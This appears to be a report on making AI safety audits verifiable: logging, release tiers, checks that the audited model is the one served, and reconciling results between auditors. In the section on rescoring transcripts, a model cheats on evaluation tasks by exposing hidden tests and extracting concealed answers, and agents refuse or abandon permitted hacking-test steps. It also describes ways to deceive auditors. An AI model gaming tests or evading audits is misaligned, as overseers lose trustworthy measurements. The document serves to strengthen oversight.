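The retry entry matters because retries could lower the measured failure rate. Harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, so a time limit mostly cuts off harmful answers. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer 30% of the time, a third of those answers time out, and the software retries without reporting it until it gets a complete answer. The measured failure rate for that prompt would be 22%. An auditor who keeps the partial outputs can find the missing failures.

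### What the guidance asks for

Several guidelines and formats cover parts of this list, but none is legally binding. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the draft of AI 800-2 for comment from January 30 to March 31, 2026, and describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. The International Network's guidance, published in July, still refers readers to that draft.

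According to a comment by Princeton researchers, NIST's draft recommends that evaluators document a test's settings and consider publishing results for each item as well as totals. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the researchers want NIST to call transcripts a prerequisite for judging the safety of agents. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and that it treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice because a model may look up the answers.

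The International Network's guidance comes closest to the full list of fields. Under it, evaluators should keep complete logs for both the tested model and the grader, along with the model version, provider, code commit and prompt templates. They should also justify their choice of temperature, report the reasoning effort, document the number of trials per item and state whether safeguards were on. The guidance doesn't include the seed among the sampling settings it names.

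*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities in the public reports they release with new models. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts before writing it. It includes the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of test items and runs, and whether anyone compared the automated grader with human graders. It also includes details that a log would normally omit, such as what result would have disproved the developer's conclusion and how long staff had to interpret the results before launch. It doesn't mention seeds or temperature by name. McCaslin and colleagues point out that STREAM assesses the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet it in full by clearly describing a weak test.

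Software can fill in many of the fields automatically. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, writes a log file for every run. The file has fields for the model, the sampling settings (including a seed), the number of repeats per item and the code version, and it stores the messages, tool calls and scores for each sample. Inspect can only log what passes through it, so a hidden system prompt or an unannounced change at the provider won't appear in the log.

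Other tools write their logs differently, and Batzner and colleagues counted 31 formats in the results they collected for more than 22,000 models. Their shared format, Every Eval Ever, can hold results from all of these formats, and they supply converters for Inspect and two other frameworks. Each record shows whether the developer or an outside party ran the test, and whether a high score is good or bad. An unknown setting is marked as missing rather than filled in with a default. Nobody can edit a record once the project has accepted it, so corrections are added separately. The project keeps conflicting results, including the two LLaMA scores.

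The format accepts incomplete records, and transcripts are optional. This suits a public archive, which would otherwise have to reject most older results, but it is too lenient for an audit.

| Guidance or format | Sampling settings | Seed | Number of samples or runs | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Document | Not mentioned in Princeton's comment | A setting to choose and document | Release is an emerging practice |
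| International Network | Document and justify | Not listed | Document | Keep in full |
| STREAM | Not listed by name | Not listed | Report | One example item and response |
| Inspect | Has a field | Has a field | Has a field | Stores them |
| Every Eval Ever | Has fields, can be missing | Can go under additional details | Has a field, can be missing | Optional |

Auditors and developers can make any of these binding by writing it into a contract. The simplest contract would name a format such as Inspect's and list the fields the auditor must fill in. The EU's Code of Practice has a general requirement for reproducibility but doesn't specify which fields a log needs.

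The International Network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also has a narrower scope than its title suggests. It excludes tests of safeguards (even simple refusal tests), tests of agents, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Many safety claims depend on these tests. The disputed claim about harmful requests needs a refusal test, a claim that an agent won't issue unauthorised refunds needs a test of the agent, and a claim that a model rarely deceives its users needs a propensity evaluation.

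The guidance says that many of its practices apply to agents, and its advice on logging would suit refusal tests equally well, but these tests need additional fields. The log of a safeguard test should show how many attempts the attacker had at each request and whether the attacker could see why a filter had blocked an attempt. The log of an agent test should include the files, accounts and web pages as they were at the start. Studies of how much AI adds to what people can do are also outside the guidance's scope, but NIST's November draft covers them and is open for comment until February 22.

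### Accounting for every run

A perfect log of one run can still mislead if the tester did five runs and chose which one to show. McCaslin and colleagues describe a related practice, in which developers publish results only for models with safeguards applied, making the models look less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. They also cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

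The best protection against selective reporting is to log every run from the first request onwards, including crashes and debugging. The International Network wants evaluators to tag each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. The software should apply the tag before the run starts, because a tester who can add it afterwards can relabel a bad final test as a debugging run. Numbering the runs in sequence makes any gap obvious. A preregistered plan identifies the run that counts, and the full list lets a second auditor see what else the tester tried.

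Testers often have good reasons to throw out a run. When the NFHA team checked its raw data by hand, it found made-up content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. A faulty template justifies starting again whether the run looked good or bad for the developer. The auditor should keep the discarded run and record the fault, so that a second auditor can check whether runs with similar faults were kept because their results were more convenient.

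The items used for tuning need to stay separate from those used for the reported result. Reusing prompts already known to cause failures overstates the risk. A developer can also understate it by adjusting the system prompt until the model passes a set of prompts, then reporting the result on that set. As a starting point, the International Network suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final test.

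Those percentages would leave the disputed audit with too few test prompts to support its claim. A quarter of 300 prompts is 75, and even if none of the 75 failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.9%, above the claimed 1%. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets is usually what matters. An auditor testing a claim about rare failures could tune the prompts and rubric on 50 items and write at least 300 new ones for the final test.

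The guidance covers rejected samples in much less detail than rejected settings, but in a safety test the samples can determine the verdict. Suppose that in the disputed audit the grader had marked 21 of the 3,000 outputs as failures and been unable to classify another 60. The failure rate would be 0.71% if the auditor dropped those 60 outputs and 2.7% if all of them were failures. The auditor should have people read the 60 outputs and should report both rates if any doubt remains.

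A second auditor can catch silent exclusions with a simple sum:

samples planned = samples scored + samples excluded + samples never obtained

If the log lists 3,000 planned outputs and 2,940 scored ones, it has to record why the other 60 were not scored. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* also recommends recording each run's parse rate, the share of outputs that the scoring software could read. If a model's parse rate falls from 99% to 90%, its behaviour may appear to have changed when only its formatting has.

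### What to release, and to whom

Publishing the whole log would make an audit easy to check, but it would also spoil the test. In the disputed audit, the developer could block the seven weak prompts and score zero on a rerun.

Transcripts containing hazardous content are the ones readers most need to check, but they are also the riskiest to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving the sensitive details out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The report would then include a statement from that body. Readers would know that someone outside the company had seen the evidence, though this gives much less assurance than repeating the test.

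Transcripts can also contain personal data, for example if the prompts came from real users or an agent opened someone's web page. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR limit what organisations may keep and for how long. Auditors can avoid much of the problem by replacing names and addresses before the run. If they replace them afterwards, the transcript no longer shows the exact text the model received.

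The cost of storage is a weak reason to keep fewer records. At about four bytes per token, 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens take up 12 megabytes. Storing 5,000 agent attempts of a million tokens each would take 20 gigabytes, or 40 cents a month if storage costs two cents per gigabyte. Saving a one-gigabyte copy of the agent's working environment after every attempt would raise that to about $100 a month. Staff time costs far more, since checking 3,000 transcripts for sensitive material would take 100 hours if each took two minutes.

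Tiered release is an option between publishing everything and publishing almost nothing. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, sorts information from evaluations of AI and biology into three tiers. The public tier includes the research question, the models tested, example tasks, the main findings and the study's limitations. The second tier, for trusted networks, adds detailed methods and full descriptions of the threats. The third, for private disclosure, includes specific weaknesses in a model and private datasets.

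These tiers depend mainly on how sensitive the information is. For an audit, it also makes sense to consider what each reader has to do with it. One possible division is:

| Material | Public | Regulator | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, decision rule, result and uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model version, settings and safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List of runs, retries and exclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
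| System prompt and grader prompt | Hash, if the text is confidential | Yes | Yes |
| Test items | A few examples | On request | All |
| Harmless transcripts | Random sample | Random sample, more on request | All |
| Harmful transcripts | Verdict and category | On request | All, on secure equipment |
| Personal data | No | Only if an investigation needs it | Only if a verdict depends on it |

The first three rows contain almost nothing that would help an attacker or spoil the test, so a developer can't plausibly cite safety as a reason to withhold the temperature or the number of discarded runs. The public version should also explain what the test was for and which uses of the system it is meant to inform. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends including both.

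A developer might reasonably require the second auditor to work on secure equipment. But it shouldn't be able to choose which transcripts the auditor sees, because it could leave out the unfavorable ones.

Some of the restrictions can also expire. Once an auditor has replaced and retired a set of test items, publishing it does little harm unless the items themselves are hazardous. Outsiders could then judge how good the prompts were and rerun them on any model still available.

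## Checking that the right model was tested and the record is true

A complete log of settings doesn't prove that the auditor tested the right model or that the transcripts are authentic. The developer might have given the auditor a safer model than the one it serves to the public, or someone might have altered the transcripts or produced them with another model.

A mismatch can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug that for weeks stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies that serve Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI. Some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. An audit of a properly working copy would not have accurately described the system that many users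 were getting.

### Comparing two sets of outputs

An auditor who can only send requests can still test whether two services behave like the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed collecting one set of answers from a reference copy of the model and another from the service, with the same prompts and settings. Two answers to one prompt are rarely identical, so their test counts the positions at which both have the same token and calculates

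D = S_ref + S_api − 2 × S_cross

S_ref is the average number of matching tokens between two reference answers to the same prompt, S_api is the average between two answers from the service, and S_cross is the average when one answer comes from each. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. If S_ref and S_api are both 12 and S_cross is 9, D is 6. To check whether chance could explain a D of 6, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value that large, the auditor treats the difference as statistically significant.

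With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save money). It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

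A difference doesn't prove cheating. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *API-TAIL* that honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. They adapted the 2024 test and a later one to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests, neither adapted test could detect a provider that secretly sent 10% of its traffic to a cheaper model.

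Their own test runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. It adjusts for temperature differences that affect the whole batch, then counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above the model's normal level. In one setting, eight such answers out of 200 were enough to flag the service. The test flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution, with less than 16 cents in API charges and a few minutes of computing.

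The tests' main weakness is in detecting close relatives of the claimed model. In one setting, the chance of detecting the previous release of the same model was never above 7%, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests. Services running at 4-bit precision also passed when the answers were short. This matters for safety audits because a developer that wanted to mislead an auditor would probably use a close relative, such as a version with extra safety training.

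Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models, so they need something else to compare a service against. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the developer's official API. It detected all 155 test substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, though so few controls can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to 17%. This method can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer whose own API serves something other than the audited model. To detect that, the auditor could save a set of answers during the audit and compare them with answers from the public service after launch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates what share of a service's traffic goes to another model.

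The choice of prompts limits what a comparison can find. A filter that blocks only questions about weapons won't change how a service continues a Wikipedia paragraph, so the auditor should include prompts from the category the safety claim covers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the 2024 test on resellers and found that one company's "GPT-5" differed statistically from the official model. It warns that a pass doesn't certify that a service is serving the model faithfully, because the test covers only the samples compared. A developer could also recognise the auditor's account and send its requests to a better model. Auditors can make this harder by testing through ordinary customer accounts.

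### Recomputing part of an answer

An auditor with the weights can check a single transcript by running its text back through the model. This is much faster than generating the transcript, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The values it computes won't exactly match those from the original run, since rounding varies between chips and batches, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

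Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the provider save a fingerprint of the model's internal state as it writes. Every 32 tokens, the software records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer, which take up 258 bytes in compressed form. The checker recomputes the values and compares them. Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a string of digits. A fingerprint passes if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the digits of the others are close enough. The limit of 38 lies between the honest and dishonest cases in their experiments:

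| What produced the fingerprint | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different chips or software | At most 28 |
| Same model with a hidden instruction added | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Changes that shift the values less could still pass. Ong and colleagues say that minor prompt changes and slight extra training are much harder to detect, and that the effect of running a model at 8-bit precision is difficult to distinguish from the noise in honest runs. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used the fingerprints in a real project that trained a model on answers generated by strangers' computers. It checked answers at random, so a cheater could not know which ones were safe to fake.

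A valid fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and save the fingerprint. A developer could therefore replace a harmful answer with a refusal and supply a genuine fingerprint for the refusal.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, uses the seed to prevent this. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. A checker who knows the seed can draw the same random numbers and calculate, for each position in the transcript,

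gap = highest total − total of the recorded token

If the highest total is 12.40, a recorded token with a total of 12.38 probably reflects a rounding difference, but a token with 9.10 almost certainly doesn't. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The auditor sets the tolerance by running honest copies of the model on several types of chip and measuring the average gap between the highest total and the recorded token's total.

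This leaves little room to cheat, mostly at positions where two or three tokens are nearly tied. The method detected 4-bit weights within about 300 tokens, and subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000. But the tolerance has to be wider when the auditor accepts more kinds of chip and software as legitimate. For one model, accepting several kinds meant the auditor could no longer tell from the average gap that a provider had used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

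An average can also hide a few doctored transcripts. If someone rewrote the 21 failures among the 3,000 outputs in the disputed audit, more than 99% of the record would still be genuine. The auditor should therefore look at the largest gaps in each transcript as well as the average across all transcripts.

A developer that chooses its own seeds can cheat more easily, by trying several and recording one that gives a safe answer. A prompt that fails 30% of the time gives a safe answer with most seeds, so this would take only a few tries. Every token in the transcript would still pass the check. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the seeds, or both sides should agree on them before the run.

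Anyone who has the weights could check 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each by recomputing them for around $10, at a few dollars per million tokens. An outsider can't do this for a closed model, but an auditor working inside the company could rerun a random sample. Karvonen and colleagues have also spot-checked companies that serve an open Llama model. They used temperature 0, which needs no shared seed, but a dishonest provider could serve the right model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

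### Publishing a hash in advance

Hashes let people commit to a file without showing it. Before an audit, the developer could publish a hash of the model's weights, and the auditor could publish a hash of the test items and the decision rule. If a second auditor later hashes the same material and gets the same result, the test items existed when the first auditor published the hash and have not changed since. Hashing two terabytes of weights takes only about 17 minutes at two gigabytes per second.

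A matching hash doesn't show that the contents are true, because anyone can hash a doctored log. The test software can leave less time for doctoring by hashing each sample as it arrives, together with the previous hash, and immediately sending the result to another party. If someone later changed sample 7, its hash and every later hash would change, and the other party would notice. The hashes wouldn't reveal a sample that the software had recorded falsely to begin with.

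The parties should also number their commitments, like the runs, and publish them all in one place. Short files are easy to guess from their hashes. Someone who sees the hash of a one-word verdict can hash "pass" and "fail" and see which matches. The parties can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and revealing the string later.

Publishing a hash of the weights doesn't show which weights a server is running. To check that, someone has to compute the hash on the server itself, and outsiders have to trust whoever does it.

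### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation uses processors that can run software in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. To know which software the hash identifies, they also need to be able to rebuild the software from public code and get the same hash.

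*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use enclaves for both the audit and the public service. The developer and the auditor encrypt the weights, test code and test items and send them to an enclave. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of all three to the result. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave too, users can check that the model's hash matches that of the audited model. They can also get a signed record of each reply, which they could show to a regulator.

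Their prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 rather than 12 cents. The 3 million tokens of the disputed audit would have taken one such machine 19 days and cost $174.

Newer GPUs support enclaves themselves, and Google has let outside evaluators use these enclaves to test a commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the pilot on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished safety prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. The evaluators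 couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts. Trask and colleagues estimated the extra computing at less than 5%, based on earlier work on the chip. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

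The 2026 pilot was a real outside evaluation, although it was reported by the organisations that took part. It was meant to protect both sides' secrets, and the procedure doesn't by itself show that the weights Google loaded are the ones its public service uses. In the published design, only aggregate scores leave the enclave before the parties shut it down, so a second auditor would have no transcripts to review. The enclave could instead export encrypted transcripts, with the auditors holding the key.

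Users of an enclave also have to trust its manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking the enclave's guarantees would require the manufacturer and the cloud provider to collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, so the evaluators relied mainly on the chip makers. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, so checkers need to reject versions with known flaws. Model size is another limit, because the pilot used machines with one GPU each and the largest models need many. NIST is working with OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the pilot's software, on evaluations of this kind and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards.

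### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer commits to its weights and then computes a proof that those weights give the recorded output for a particular input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Proofs for large models used to be very slow. The 2024 system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. That pass covered about 2,000 tokens, so proving a finished answer of that length in one pass would take minutes. Ong and colleagues estimated that it would take weeks, but they assumed a separate proof for each token.

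Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for a 32-billion-parameter model, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The per-parameter figure for zkLLM is 30.2 trillionths, though part of the difference comes from Sable's better hardware. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, but FlashProve, another 2026 system, does. It runs at a similar speed on a much larger mixture-of-experts model, counting only the parameters each token uses.

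*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published proof systems take roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. The two that report a comparison are between 10 and 1,000 times slower than running the model normally. At those rates, proving the 3 million tokens of the disputed audit would take between 17 hours and 31 days on one machine. A developer could do that for one audit, but not for every reply to the public. Long agent transcripts would take more time per token, because attention makes up more of the computation.

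*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals randomly chosen parts. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. The developer has to reveal some of its weights, and a checker could miss a change confined to a small part of the calculation.

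Even a perfect proof shows only that the committed model can produce the recorded answers. It doesn't show that the public gets that model, that the grader scored the answers correctly, or that the developer didn't discard a worse run.

### What an ordinary inspection can do

Most of these checks have a simpler alternative if the auditor has a right of access.

| Check | Who must cooperate | Use in real audits by late 2026 | Ordinary alternative |
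|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | Nobody, if the auditor has a reference | Audits of commercial APIs | Signed statement of the version served |
| Recomputing answers | Holder of the weights, and the provider for seeds or fingerprints | Spot checks of open models | Rerun a sample on the developer's premises |
| Hash commitments | Whoever holds the file | Hashes of the software in Google's pilot | Sealed copy with a regulator |
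| Hardware attestation | Developer, auditor and chip maker | Google's pilot | Inspector watches the test |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Developer | No published safety audit found | Inspector compares weights on site |

An inspector could compute the hash of the weights on the test server and on randomly chosen public servers, compare the system prompts and safeguards, and read the deployment records. This might take a few days of staff time, but it would work for the largest models and wouldn't slow the service down. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also want automated monitoring for configuration changes, which an inspection would miss if they happened afterward.

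Inspectors can be deceived too, for example if engineers show them only some of the servers. To make that harder, inspectors could choose the servers from billing or network records and have another auditor compare outputs through ordinary customer accounts.

For most audits, I would expect published hashes, auditor-chosen seeds and an inspection to be better value than zero-knowledge proofs.

Enclaves and proofs are more useful when the two sides can't agree on an inspector, or when the prompts are too sensitive to show the developer, as when a government tests a model's cyberattack skills.

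## Comparing results and settling disagreement

In the disputed audit, the developer saw no failures in 300 outputs and the auditor saw 21 in 3,000. If each of the seven weak prompts fails 30% of the time, the developer had about an 8% chance (0.7⁷) of seeing no failures, so luck is a plausible explanation. But the two sides may also have tested different system prompts, or the auditor's grader may have been stricter. They can look for the cause in four steps:

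1. Test whether chance could explain the gap.
2. Compare the two configurations.
3. Have both graders score the same transcripts.
4. Rerun the test, changing one thing at a time.

The steps that take the least effort come first, and only the last one needs new access to the model. The parties should compare configurations and scoring even if the first step shows that chance could explain the difference in results, because the difference may still have another cause.

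### Testing for chance

The 8% figure treats the 30% as exact, although the auditor estimated it from only ten samples per prompt. A permutation test avoids that assumption. Each weak prompt has 11 outputs in total, ten from the auditor and one from the developer, and three of the 11 are failures. If both sides tested the same system, the developer's output is equally likely to be any of the 11, so it has an 8 in 11 chance of being harmless. The chance that this happened on all seven prompts is

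(8/11)⁷ ≈ 0.11

By the usual 5% standard, 11% is too high to rule out luck. If the developer had taken three samples of each prompt and still seen no failures, the same calculation would give about 0.2%, and the parties would need another explanation.

For failure rates or scores that aren't close to zero, laboratories often use the E_n score:

E_n = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their margins of error at about 95% confidence. Laboratories treat the results as consistent if E_n is between −1 and 1.

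In late 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives scores of 94.8 ± 0.6 for Britain and 96.4 ± 0.5 for the United States. It doesn't define "±", but both figures match one standard error for the benchmark's 1,319 questions. The margins at 95% confidence would then be about 1.2 and 1.0, which gives

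E_n = (96.4 − 94.8) / √(1.2² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.02

The two scores are borderline consistent. A reader who took the "±" figures as 95% margins would calculate an E_n of about 2 and conclude that the institutes clearly disagreed.

The E_n score is reliable only if the margins of error are realistic. A laboratory that states a very large margin will appear to agree with everyone. If the margins cover only sampling error, the score will flag ordinary differences between laboratories, which the ISO 5725 limits allow for. The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent, but both institutes asked the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would detect smaller differences. The score doesn't work for the developer's result of 0 failures in 300, because the usual standard error formula gives zero when there are no failures.

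### Comparing configurations

Singapore's first GSM8K score was 89.9, more than six points below the American one. If Singapore's margin is calculated in the same way, E_n is about 3.4, so chance is not a credible explanation. All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight. The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the text and in the limits they set on the length of the model's reasoning. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2.

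The gap was even wider on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American team told the model to reason before answering, spent time refining detailed instructions, and got a score of 82.7. The British team gave basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3, while the Singapore team gave basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5. All three scores are correct for their configurations, so if a developer's claim doesn't specify the prompt, an auditor can't tell which score to check it against.

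The network ran two more joint exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2025) describes one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the other, which covered agents. For the cybersecurity part of that exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office first agreed on a baseline for two open models, with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the same tools. They then varied one setting at a time.

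Most of the settings made little difference to the success rate. Changing the agent's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did removing a tool, because the agents usually found another way to do the task. Doubling the token limit barely helped. Temperature affected only one of the two models, whose success rate fell at settings above 0.85. Seah and colleagues suggest that the second model was less sensitive because its other sampling settings already excluded unlikely tokens. Two auditors whose settings differ only in temperature might therefore agree about one model and disagree about another.

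The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off. This helps in planning capability tests, where agents often succeed, but five attempts would still miss most rare failures.

Results are harder to reconcile when two teams build their own test software. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a test by the Singaporean and Korean institutes of whether agents leak sensitive data during routine office work. Both institutes used the same three models, 12 scenarios, scoring criteria and grading model, with ten runs per scenario. But they built their environments separately. Korea connected agents to some live services where Singapore used imitations, and the two had different ways of simulating the user and of stopping long runs. These are the results on the six scenarios that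 Singapore designed:

| Model | Fully correct, Singapore's runs | Fully correct, Korea's runs | Fully safe, Singapore's runs | Fully safe, Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| B | 58% | 35% | 100% | 98% |
| C | 50% | 43% | 55% | 48% |

The two institutes' correctness scores for Model B differed by 23 points, which gives an E_n of about 1.3. Their safety results were much closer, and both would have picked Model B as the safest. A regulator who only needed to know which agent leaked least could therefore rely on either team, but a company couldn't rely on either to compare how well the agents did their work.

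The institutes deliberately kept the differences between their environments, so the results can't show which difference lowered Model B's score. The tables do suggest a partial cause for one gap, in Model C's results on Korea's six scenarios. Singapore excluded 17 runs that hit its step limit, while Korea excluded none. Model C was fully correct in 34 of the 52 runs that Singapore counted, or 65%, compared with 50% in Korea. If Singapore had counted Model C's eight excluded runs as failures, its figure would have been 57%, closing more than half of the gap.

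### Rescoring the same transcripts

Two parties can agree on every transcript and still report very different results. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold.

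| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Dropping the disputed attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks and made the interval extremely wide, so it was not a neutral compromise. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

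Taking more samples wouldn't have fixed this, because the result depended on the scoring rule. METR also believes that the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a second auditor might see a different amount of cheating. The test plan should therefore state how the auditor will detect and score cheating. If the verdict depends on the scoring rule, the auditor should report the result under each rule.

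Cheating is one of several scoring problems that *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects from published evaluations. A scoring bug in one set of software tasks led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Another benchmark's overly strict tolerance for numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%. In their own study of an airline customer-service test, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had cut by nearly half the measured rate at which leading agents succeeded on all five attempts.

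Refusals can distort a score too. The British AI Security Institute investigated unexpectedly low scores on a hacking test and found that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had quietly stopped trying. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a keyword search for phrases such as "sorry" missed many of these refusals, so the institute built a grader to sort them into categories. An auditor who mistakes refusals for a lack of skill may conclude that a model is harmless, even though someone who bypasses its safeguards could get it to do much more.

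In the disputed audit, each side's grader should score all 3,300 transcripts. If the developer's grader flags only 6 of the auditor's 21 failures, most of the gap comes from scoring. People should then read the disputed transcripts without knowing which side produced them or what either grader decided. They may find the rubric ambiguous, for example about answers that discourage drug use but describe how to inject. If so, the parties need to clarify the claim and should report both rates until they do.

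### Checking the graders

An automated grader's verdicts can also change from one run to the next. *Into the Unknown* (2026) measured this by having GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times, then counting how often all four of a grader's verdicts agreed. This check is especially useful when a submission must meet every criterion to pass, because a change on one criterion can then reverse the overall verdict.

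Disagreements between graders and people add up in the same way. In Singapore's half of the data-leakage test, people checked a tenth of the attempts. They agreed with the grader on 99.3% of individual criteria but only 91.7% of whole attempts, which had about 11 criteria each. In Korea's half, people and the grader agreed on 95.6% of individual criteria.

A grader can also be consistently wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures graders' consistency separately from their agreement with people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that two graders whose scores tracked human scores equally well differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated scores made each grader more stable but no more accurate. Comparing a grader's scores with human scores on 30 to 100 essays was enough to correct most of the correctable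 error.

Graders of safety tests are often too lenient. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses, and the automated grader agreed with the human labels on 234 of them. It wrongly flagged 10 harmless responses and missed 26 harmful ones. The paper's other figures imply that about 194 responses were harmful, so the grader missed around 13% of them. The paper reports a lower miss rate, 9.6%, because it divides the misses by all 270 responses.

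Seah and colleagues found much more disagreement when they tested agents for fraud and data leaks. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than people, though they were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for having started, but some graders passed it because it hadn't finished.

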